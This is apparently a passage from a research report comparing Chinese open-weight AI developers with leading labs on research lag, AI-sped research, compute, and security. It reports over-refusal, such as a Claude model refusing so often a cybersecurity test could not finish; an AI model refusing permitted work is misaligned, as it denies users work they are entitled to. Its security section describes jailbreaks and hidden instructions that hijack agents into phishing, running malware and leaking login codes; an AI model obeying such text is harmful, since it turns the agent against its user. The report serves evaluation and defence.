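| Fast chip code | KernelBench, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | 37 days |
| Research engineering | METR's research tasks, early 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3 Opus | nearly 10 months |
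| Research engineering | METR's research tasks, early 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | about 8 months |
| Unusual machine-learning problems | WeirdML, August 2025 | Best open-weight models | None, still below o1 | over 11 months |
| Training and tuning | PostTrainBench, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | No separate result | unknown |
| Reproducing papers | PaperBench | No current follower | – | unknown |
| Research judgement | METR's judgement tasks, November 2026 | None reported | – | unknown |

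DeepSeek's early models were further behind in AI research than in other work. METR found that DeepSeek-V3 could work on its own about as well as the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was six months older. On AI research tasks, V3 only matched the weaker Claude 3 Opus. R1 was 130 days (about four months) behind on Raschka's general index but about eight months behind on METR's research tasks. METR had few models to compare them with, so these matches are rough. By June 2025, METR judged DeepSeek's newest models similar to the frontier of late 2024 at working alone in general, but that result doesn't measure research separately.

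The lag was longer still on WeirdML. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 there. R1 came out four months after o1-preview but did not catch up with it. An updated R1 in May 2025 got closer, and Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 only matched DeepSeek. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open-weight model had matched it.

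In July 2026, by contrast, Scaling01 placed Kimi K3 beside Claude Fable 5 at the top of KernelBench, although K3 was about five months behind overall on the preliminary ECI. The two models also performed about equally in Moonshot's own 24-hour trial of the same skill. K3's lag on this skill was 37 days counting from Fable 5's launch, or 100 days counting from the restricted launch of Mythos Preview, if that model was already as good as Fable 5. Even 100 days is shorter than K3's overall lag, so followers trail by different amounts in different parts of research.

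It is unusually easy to train a model to write fast chip code, because a program can check a kernel's output and measure its speed within seconds. Followers with few chips also have a strong reason to get more out of each one. Most research lacks these conditions, so K3's success with kernels is weak evidence about the rest of AI research.

The most informative tests have no usable results for followers. Scaling01 used a PostTrainBench result for K3 to calculate the preliminary ECI, but reported only the combined score. No independent tester seems to have published PaperBench scores for a current follower. The WeirdML and RE-Bench results predate K3 by about a year or more, and Moonshot has since improved its models substantially, so we cannot use those results to determine whether the longer lag in research engineering still exists.

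### Fast feedback and slow judgement

METR's November 2026 update covers a wider range of research skills. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. They compared models with people on the same tasks, as METR had before, but added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. On coding and optimisation (improving a measurable result, such as a program's running time), the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. When METR introduced RE-Bench in 2024, the best agents beat experts given two hours but not those given eight.

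Models did much worse on tasks that needed judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning gets less feedback on such tasks because no program can quickly distinguish good answers from bad ones. Kinniment and colleagues say models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level.

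The findings reported in the update cover the best public models and do not include an estimate of how far followers lag. A follower that had copied the leaders' skill at optimisation could still be far behind them in judgement, or both could have equally poor judgement.

OpenAI describes a similar division of labour in its own research. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

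A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. Udinmwen (2026) gives some of its figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Writing fast kernels is one part of that inference work, so K3's place on KernelBench is probably weak evidence of how well it would do on a company's full inference software.

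Benchmark time horizons may also be a poor guide to research inside a company. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates that extend METR's time horizons using ECI scores. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Much of the difference may be because real research is messier than METR's tasks.

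Followers can copy little research judgement from leaders' models as long as those models lack it. The leaders' advantage in this part of research comes from their staff and what those people have learned from experiments that outsiders never see.

### How much has AI sped up the leaders?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers one company. Anthropic gave METR internal data on its training runs, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

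METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to at least 1.5 times its old level. Anthropic had published a similar minimum estimate about six weeks earlier. The result still surprised many forecasters, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

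Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material. It also reported finding no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion.

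Anthropic's reason for the redactions suggests it believes that competitors could use some of what it has learned. That part of its lead depends on secrecy and could be lost through a leak or a few departing employees, unlike a lead that depends on owning more chips.

The public evidence allows more than one reading. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. That jump might come from training a much larger model, with little help from AI researchers. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes this explanation harder to defend. But dprkay (2026) replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fits quite well. On that reading, progress has lastingly accelerated, but by less than METR's central estimate.

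Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own work, according to its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as recounted in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and greater investment.

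By the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, was calling recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains. He said this in an interview reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI may have contributed more to the models Google released after Argon. He may also have been less precise than the safety report, which had to set out measurements.

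The data on OpenAI are mixed as well. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, have broken from their earlier trend, while the ECI and METR's own capability index have not. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, so better prediction need not bring an equal gain in problem solving.

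AI has therefore probably sped up research at Anthropic, perhaps by a lot, while the evidence for its two main rivals is weaker.

### How a faster leader could pull away

Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 ECI points for open-weight models, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If a follower is 8 points behind and both it and the leader steadily gain 14 points a year, the recent pace of the frontier, the backward-looking and forward-looking lags are both 6.9 months.

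AI now doubles the leader's pace to 28 points a year, while the follower continues at 14.

| Time since the speed-up | Gap in points | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 6.9 months | 6.9 months |
| 6 months | 15 | 6.9 months | 12.9 months |
| 1 year | 22 | 9.4 months | 18.9 months |
| 2 years | 36 | 15.4 months | 30.9 months |

The backward-looking lag stays the same for almost seven months, because the follower is still repeating progress that the leader made at its old pace. The lag starts to grow only after the follower reaches the score the leader had at the start. Most published lags are backward-looking, so they could stay short well after a leader had started to widen its lead. The gap in points and the forward-looking lag would show the change earlier.

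The process reinforces itself if the leader's better models speed up its research again. In July 2026, though, Scaling01's trend lines showed only one leader, Anthropic, improving clearly faster than the best followers. Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year with Mythos Preview included and 18 without it, compared with about 16 for Z.ai and about 14 each for OpenAI and Moonshot. Each trend is based on a handful of models.

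### Can followers use the same tools?

Followers' researchers can also use AI, including the models that leaders sell. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how much the choice of model matters. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which is about four months newer, and asked them to make a fine-tuning program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. However, the study covered only one task, and that task suits AI well.

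That advantage goes to anyone with access to the newer model. In the worked example, if the follower's pace also doubled at the start, the gap would stay at 8 points and both lags would shrink to 3.4 months. If the follower doubled its pace only once it had a model as good as the leader's first one, about seven months later, the gap would grow to 16 points and stay there, and both lags would return to 6.9 months. The lead would keep growing in months only if the leader sped up further before followers could adopt the tools behind the first speed-up, or used those tools better than followers could.

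Leading developers have exclusive use of their best models for some time, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. Chinese developers who cannot get around Anthropic's ban on using Claude can use their own models instead, as Moonshot did with an early version of K3.

A different objection is that computing power for experiments limits research more than labour does. Economists often describe work that needs two inputs with a formula such as:

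research pace = √(labour × compute)

This version assumes that labour and compute matter equally. If AI quadruples the labour and compute stays the same, research goes twice as fast. A follower with a tenth of the compute and the same labour would work at about 32% of the leader's pace. The same AI would also double the follower's pace, so that percentage would stay the same.

Followers do worse if every experiment needs a fixed amount of both labour and compute. More AI labour then doesn't help a developer whose chips are all in use, while a leader with spare chips can still benefit. Google's explanation for Argon's high score suggests that compute remains important even for leaders. OpenAI also warns that other bottlenecks will keep its overall progress from rising as fast as its output of code and experiments. A tighter compute limit reduces what a leader gains from automating labour,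 but it also makes it harder for a poorer follower to catch up.

AI researchers also use compute themselves. Udinmwen reports that some of OpenAI's researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Over 250 working days, that would be about $5.8 million per person. At that rate, MiniMax's entire R&D compute spending from late 2024 to autumn 2025, $141 million, would have paid for coding agents for only about 25 researchers, leaving nothing for training models. OpenAI's real costs are lower if the figure uses retail prices, and most researchers presumably spend much less.

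## Are followers' models easier to jailbreak and hijack?

A model has to resist people who try to misuse it or turn it against its own user. Followers' models now refuse nearly all openly harmful requests, but attackers get past those refusals far more easily than they get past the defences of Claude or GPT. This gap seems to exist more because followers give these defences a low priority than because they are expensive to build.

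### What a secure model has to resist

Security involves at least three separate abilities:

- Refusing harmful requests. A user openly asks for help with malware, for example, and the model declines.
- Resisting jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.
- Resisting agent hijacking. An outsider hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read, hoping that the agent will follow them against its user's wishes.

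Refusals and jailbreak resistance protect other people from the user, while hijacking resistance protects the user from outsiders. A model can be good at one kind of protection and bad at the other.

Developers can train defences into the model or build them around it. Filters that read requests and answers, and monitoring that looks for suspicious accounts, run on the developer's servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model runs it without them, and can also train the refusals out of it. CAISI therefore treats its jailbreak results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them. The person running a model has no reason to remove its defences against hijacking, because they want that protection.

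Leaders can also repair a closed model after release. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that testers from the nonprofit FAR.AI bypassed all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards before its launch, and that OpenAI fixed the flaw in time. An open-weight developer can release a better version, but people can keep using the copies they already downloaded.

### DeepSeek's results in 2025

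CAISI, part of the standards institute NIST, published the first detailed comparison in September 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. When attacked with a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

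Agents using R1-0528 were also easier to hijack. On average, they were 12 times as likely as agents using American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. In one of these tasks, DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

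Ticong reports that CAISI ran downloaded weights, so its tests excluded any filters on DeepSeek's own service. The missing filters may not explain the whole gap, because the American group included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. If the 8% average covers gpt-oss, training alone can probably defeat most attacks of this kind.

### GLM-5.2 against old and new attacks

Nine months later, GLM-5.2, another follower's model, did much better in CAISI's hijacking test, with no successful hijackings. The test puts a model in charge of a simulated workspace and hides attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. The attacks pursue four malicious goals. For each combination of model, goal and hiding place, CAISI used preliminary trials to pick the best of 31 publicly available attacks, then measured how often it worked in new trials.

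CAISI also used an automated system that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. The test covered only one malicious goal and one place to hide the attack, with five runs. The closed American models had their developers' outer safeguards switched on, while GLM-5.2 had only its training, so the test cannot show which developer trained its model better.

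Public and adaptive attacks can have very different success rates against the same model, because a developer can prepare for attacks it has already seen. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* gives an early example from tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The strongest previously known attack worked 11% of the time. British and American testers then developed new attacks on one set of tasks and tried them on another, where the best worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three simulated environments they weren't designed for.

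Repeated attempts also make attacks more likely to succeed. When CAISI tried attacks for five malicious tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed, so the model must have resisted some of the tasks nearly every time. An average can hide such differences between tasks.

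GLM-5.2's perfect result is thus comparable to a perfect score on a public benchmark. Z.ai may have trained the model on these attacks or similar ones. Such training would still protect users from anyone who copies an attack from the internet. Public tests can also identify a weak follower. On established benchmarks for resisting hijacking, Ubicloud, a cloud company, scored Kimi K2.6 at 99.8 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.8 at 100 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at only 59. These tests can't show how far Kimi K2.6 is behind Opus, because both scored at or near the maximum.

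### A contest in which every model fell

The largest comparison comes from a public contest held by the security company Gray Swan with several leading developers and the British and American institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, keep the user from noticing. Contestants hijacked every model at least once.

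Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Moonshot's Kimi K2 at 4.8%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 139 of them for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once against Opus 4.5, and about 8 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The leaders' best defences therefore slow attackers but don't stop them. But contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, so most real attackers would find hijacking an agent harder.

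Dziemian and colleagues later selected some of the successful attacks and reran them on all the models and two extra ones, including Gemini 3 Pro. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Share of selected attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Alibaba Qwen3 VL | 53% |

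Followers did badly here, but so did Amazon and, until Gemini 3 Pro, Google. Robustness had only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship with scores on the science test GPQA Diamond. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 85% on it, yet contestants' attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on the model family and its training than on general ability. A follower that catches up in science or coding therefore won't necessarily catch up in security.

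The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Developers who test only against attacks that beat weak models will therefore overestimate their own defences. The 95 attacks that Gray Swan published are of this weaker kind, since they worked on Qwen but on no closed model. Gray Swan gave its partner developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models.

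### Refusals that fail under pressure

Recent followers' models can refuse direct harmful requests and still be easy to jailbreak. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) describes FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which blocked every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. When the testers used three simple attacks, 98% to 100% of attempts succeeded in every subject. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers could have been useful to an attacker.

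Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, shows the same pattern. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, but up to 99.4% under a single simple attack.

By contrast, FAR.AI found no way to break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol reliably for less than an estimated $14,000. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also covers xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were much cheaper to break, and costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold. The quickest attack on DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 15 minutes of work, which would cost $50 even at $200 an hour. FAR.AI may have counted costs differently in the two studies, but a difference this large probably reflects a real gap in protection.

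GLM-5.2 has a different weakness. It never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working cyberattacks in 10 agent tasks without an openly malicious purpose. Kimi K3 didn't refuse either when CAISI and its British counterpart tested it. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 cybersecurity requests with a clearly malicious purpose. It refused most of them, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and those jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

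The nonprofit SaferAI similarly found that GLM-5.2 refused no tasks in offensive cybersecurity or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity test. In biology, CAISI found GLM-5.2 more cautious than other Chinese models but much less cautious than American ones.

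Some of this permissiveness may be deliberate. Security staff need to understand attacks, so a model that refuses all such work is less useful to them. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems.

### Removing a skill instead of guarding it

Because users can strip refusals from downloaded weights, an open-weight developer may prefer to leave dangerous skills out of the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the uncut data.

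The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the gain over its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had solved only 33.3%. Attacking software draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was improving at the same time, so removing the obvious material has a limited effect. The public benefits even less because DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test.

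Still, Moonshot gave up points on a skill that Z.ai was advertising. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai added training data and environments for security work to GLM-5.3, then delayed releasing the weights because of the cyber risk. Both companies evidently take misuse seriously enough to accept some commercial cost. But less than three weeks after Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, FAR.AI showed how easily an attacker could get past the model's refusals.

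### Is robustness expensive or just neglected?

DeepSeek provides the clearest evidence of neglect. One of the attacks that defeated V4 Pro was a public jailbreak for the previous model, V3.2, which worked unchanged. Struppek and colleagues ran their attacks through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added a filter. Blocking a jailbreak that is already public should be easy, even if training a model to resist every jailbreak is hard.

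Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University made a version of DeepSeek's R1 with added protection, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. Because that claim covers only common threats, it doesn't show that the model would resist a determined attacker.

Attack data doesn't seem very expensive either. Gray Swan's contest had a prize pool of $40,000 and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or less than $5 in prizes for each. That excludes staff and computing costs, but $40,000 would buy only 20 to 200 ordinary training tasks from RL environment suppliers. A follower can also buy attack data, as the American start-up Reflection did for its open-weight model, Beam.

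Leaders do not appear to publish what they spend on safeguards, so the best available guide to what safety training requires is Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It describes training one version of the model for difficult agent tasks and another for safety and general behaviour, then combining the two. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the fine-tuning data for the safety version, and safety tasks had a 5% weight in its reinforcement learning. These shares suggest that safety needs only a small part of a follower's budget, although they leave out the cost of training a second version.

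The report gives hijacking rates for Beam of 3.1% and 3.6%, which fell to 0.3% and zero when its developer, Reflection, added a short written policy. Anyone running the model can add such a policy at almost no cost. But the figures are Reflection's own, and we can't compare them directly with CAISI's results or the contest's.

A larger drawback is lost usefulness. In Reflection's own test, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests but answers only 81.5% of harmless ones. Reinforcement learning raised the safety version's rate of correct refusals by 8.3% and cut its rate of answering harmless requests by 10.5%. Combining the two versions reversed much of this, lowering the rate of correct refusals by 4.4% and raising the rate of answering harmless requests by 9.9%.

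A bigger model can reduce the trade-off. When Reflection increased the safety version from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same data and method, unnecessary refusals fell by nearly half, although the model became slightly worse at refusing harmful requests. Followers with small models may therefore have to choose between annoying customers with unnecessary refusals and answering more harmful requests. Leaders face this trade-off too, as Claude Fable 5's handovers to Opus 4.8 on SWE-Marathon showed.

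Results for Google and xAI are further evidence that money isn't the main obstacle. Both can spend far more than DeepSeek or Z.ai, yet FAR.AI jailbroke their models cheaply. Google's resistance to hijacking also improved quickly: 45% of the rerun attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. If robustness depended mainly on budgets, Google should have been near the top from the start.

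The argument that defenses are expensive to copy is strongest when attackers adapt. A developer then has to keep finding new attacks, training against them, adjusting its filters and checking that ordinary users can still work, which takes experienced staff as well as data. GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack but gave way to tailored attacks sooner than the American models did. That result fits this explanation, but it would also fit a developer that has only recently started working on defenses.

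Nobody seems to have measured the lag in months either. To do so, testers would have to run the same new attacks on older American models and on today's followers, with safeguards outside the model switched off for both. Repeating the tests with each developer's normal safeguards on would show how much of the leaders' advantage comes from filters that developers can't enforce on open-weight models.

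Followers have more reason to prevent hijacking than jailbreaks, because a hijacked agent harms the paying customer, while a jailbroken model mostly harms other people. Chinese rules don't make up for the weaker incentive to prevent jailbreaks. The Stanford researcher Graham Webster, cited by The Next Web, says the rules focus more on political content and social stability than on cyberattacks or biological weapons. GLM-5.2 resists known hijacking attacks but develops cyberattacks when asked, as these incentives would lead us to expect. The gap in hijacking resistance will probably close before the gap in jailbreak resistance, at least for attacks developers already know about.

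## Can a follower with an equally good model be held back by too little computing power?

A follower that matched a leader in every ability covered so far would still need chips to run its model. With too few, it could solve the same hard problem as the leader, but it could not run as many agents or serve as many customers, and it would take longer to train its next model. Chinese followers spend far less on compute than the leaders, and several showed signs of shortage in 2026. The shortage affects the followers more than their customers, because other companies can run open-weight models on their own chips.

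### Three uses for compute after training

After training a model, a developer can use more compute to get more work out of it in three ways:

- Longer reasoning on one problem. The model writes more steps before it answers, or makes several attempts and keeps the best.
- Many agents in parallel. Copies of the model divide up a large job or work on separate ones.
- Many customers at once. Everyone waiting for an answer takes up some of the developer's chips.

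Extra compute can also make up for a weaker model. In the British institute's 20-hour network attack, Kimi K3 finished one run in ten, while the strongest American models finished six or seven. If K3's true success rate is 10% and its runs are independent, it would need ten runs to have a 65% chance of at least one success, which is about the American models' chance in a single run.

A score at a fixed token budget doesn't reflect any of these three uses of computing power. When AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same network, it allowed every model up to 100 million tokens per run. A developer with more chips could have let its model work for longer. Each run also used a single agent, so the score would be the same whether the developer could run one copy or a million. And a tester, as a single customer, can't tell how the service would cope with a million others.

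Token budgets also don't measure how much compute a model needs for each token, which varies between models. Scaling01 lists model size, token efficiency and the true cost of serving among what benchmarks leave out, and thinks K3 still needs more tokens than American models to reason through a problem. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 infers from a remark by the head of Cursor that Claude Opus 4.8 has around 1.5 trillion. If so, K3 may need more chips to do the same work, though a model doesn't have to use all its parameters for every token.

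### How many copies can run at once?

A developer's chips can produce a certain number of tokens per second, which the running copies of the model share:

copies running at once = total tokens per second / tokens per second per copy

A leader with 100,000 chips that each produce 1,000 tokens per second would produce 100 million tokens per second. If each copy of its model works at 50 tokens per second, the leader could run 2 million copies at once.

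A follower has 10,000 of the same chips, but its model needs only a third of the compute per token, so each chip produces 3,000 tokens per second. Together the chips produce 30 million tokens per second, enough for 600,000 copies. The leader has ten times the chips but only 3.3 times the copies. To match the leader's number of copies, the follower would need a model that used a tenth of the compute per token.

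If the follower's model needs twice as many tokens as the leader's to finish a job, its 600,000 copies do as much work as 300,000 of the leader's, and the leader does 6.7 times as much work overall. If the follower's chips are also half as fast, the leader does 13 times as much, which is more than its advantage in chips.

The example also assumes that both developers use every chip to run finished models. The leader could run 600,000 copies on 30% of its chips and use the rest for research and training, but the follower would need all of its chips to run that many.

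Developers can run more copies of a model on the same chips by running each copy more slowly. A chip processes many requests together, and adding requests usually raises its total output but makes each user wait longer. Slow service can therefore be a sign that a developer has too few chips, although it can also mean that the model is large.

Memory also matters, because chips have to store the earlier text of every session, and agents' sessions are long. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A follower with older chips may therefore be further behind in running agents than in raw computing power.

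### What leaders and followers spend

Anthropic's more than tenfold lead over MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu) in 2025 covers two kinds of compute, which Epoch AI separates using the two Chinese companies' share-listing documents and press reports about Anthropic. The companies' figures cover different periods, so the last row scales each total to a full year at the same rate.

| Compute spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
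|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Inference | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Total, scaled to a year | $6.8 billion | $240 million | $384 million |

On these figures, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much as the other two combined, including about 7 times as much on research and development and 39 times as much on inference. But its revenue was also about 36 times theirs, so the followers probably spent little on inference mainly because they had few customers. If they were short of chips, it would become apparent only once demand grew.

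Demand and Anthropic's spending both grew in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter and that its spending is growing fourfold a year.

The followers' results for the first half of 2026 set an upper limit on what they spent on compute. MiniMax reported $96 million in cost of sales and $297 million in research and development (卜, 2026, *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*). Z.ai spent about 2.83 billion yuan, or $420 million, on the same two items, based on figures in 李 (2026), *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*. Even if all of this had gone on compute, which it did not, the two companies together would have spent about $407 million a quarter.

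That is about a 25th of Anthropic's spending in the third quarter. Part of the difference arises because Anthropic's figure is from a later period. If its spending grew fourfold a year, Anthropic would have spent around $6 billion a quarter in the first half of the year, still about 15 times the followers' upper limit. The gap has therefore probably widened since 2025.

Alibaba runs its own cloud business and presumably has much more compute than MiniMax and Z.ai, which are small companies. Among the leaders, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had much less computing power than OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet Anthropic's models were at least as good a few months later. A developer can evidently reach the frontier with less compute than its best-equipped rival. A gap of ten times or more is harder to overcome, and Epoch AI doubts that distillation and other savings can fully make up for it.

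### Signs of shortage at the followers

Moonshot ran short of computing power within days of announcing Kimi K3 on 16 July. On 19 July it stopped accepting new subscribers and said demand was close to the limits of its capacity (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot promised to reopen subscriptions in batches. Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models.

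Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, agreed that Moonshot had too few chips for the surge in demand. But he thought the main reason was more likely that Moonshot had underestimated K3's popularity, according to ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026). Well-funded companies make that mistake too, so the pause in new subscriptions is better evidence of a temporary shortage than of a lasting one.

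李 reports that Z.ai's average API price roughly doubled during the year and that its coding subscriptions also became more expensive. Meanwhile, its cost per token fell by about 80%. But customers were using more than 40 times as many tokens as at the start of the year, so Z.ai would still have had to spend eight times as much to serve them. Companies normally raise prices when they cannot fully meet demand, but Z.ai's models had also improved, and it launched a small model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at about a tenth of GLM-5.2's price.

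The evidence from MiniMax is mixed. 财经网's *MiniMax B 端收入增7倍 公司半年收入达去年全年1.5倍* (2026) reports that its customers used 20 times as many tokens in July as in January, and that its founder, Yan Junjie, said energy and computing power were limited. 第一财经's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026) adds that MiniMax gives its text models priority for computing power, with about four times the training resources of its video models. That doesn't by itself show a shortage, because every developer has to divide its chips. MiniMax also planned to cut the running cost of its next text model to about a third and lower its prices to attract more users, which it probably wouldn't do if it expected to turn customers away.

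DeepSeek and Z.ai have both had trouble finishing their next flagship models, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. A source told Reuters that the release could now slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026). Both articles attribute the delays to OpenAI's and Anthropic's stronger defences against distillation as well as to the chip shortage, so the delays don't show how much harm the shortage did by itself.

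Leaders are short of compute too. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in AI this year and concluded that even this would not meet demand. Slow service or a waiting list is therefore weak evidence that a follower is worse off than a leader. But leaders can buy as many of the newest chips as manufacturers can deliver, while Chinese companies need to find a legal way to use them.

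### The American rule on renting chips abroad

American export controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but until recently a Chinese developer could rent the same chips remotely in a data centre elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to stop companies from getting round the controls this way.

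The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there.

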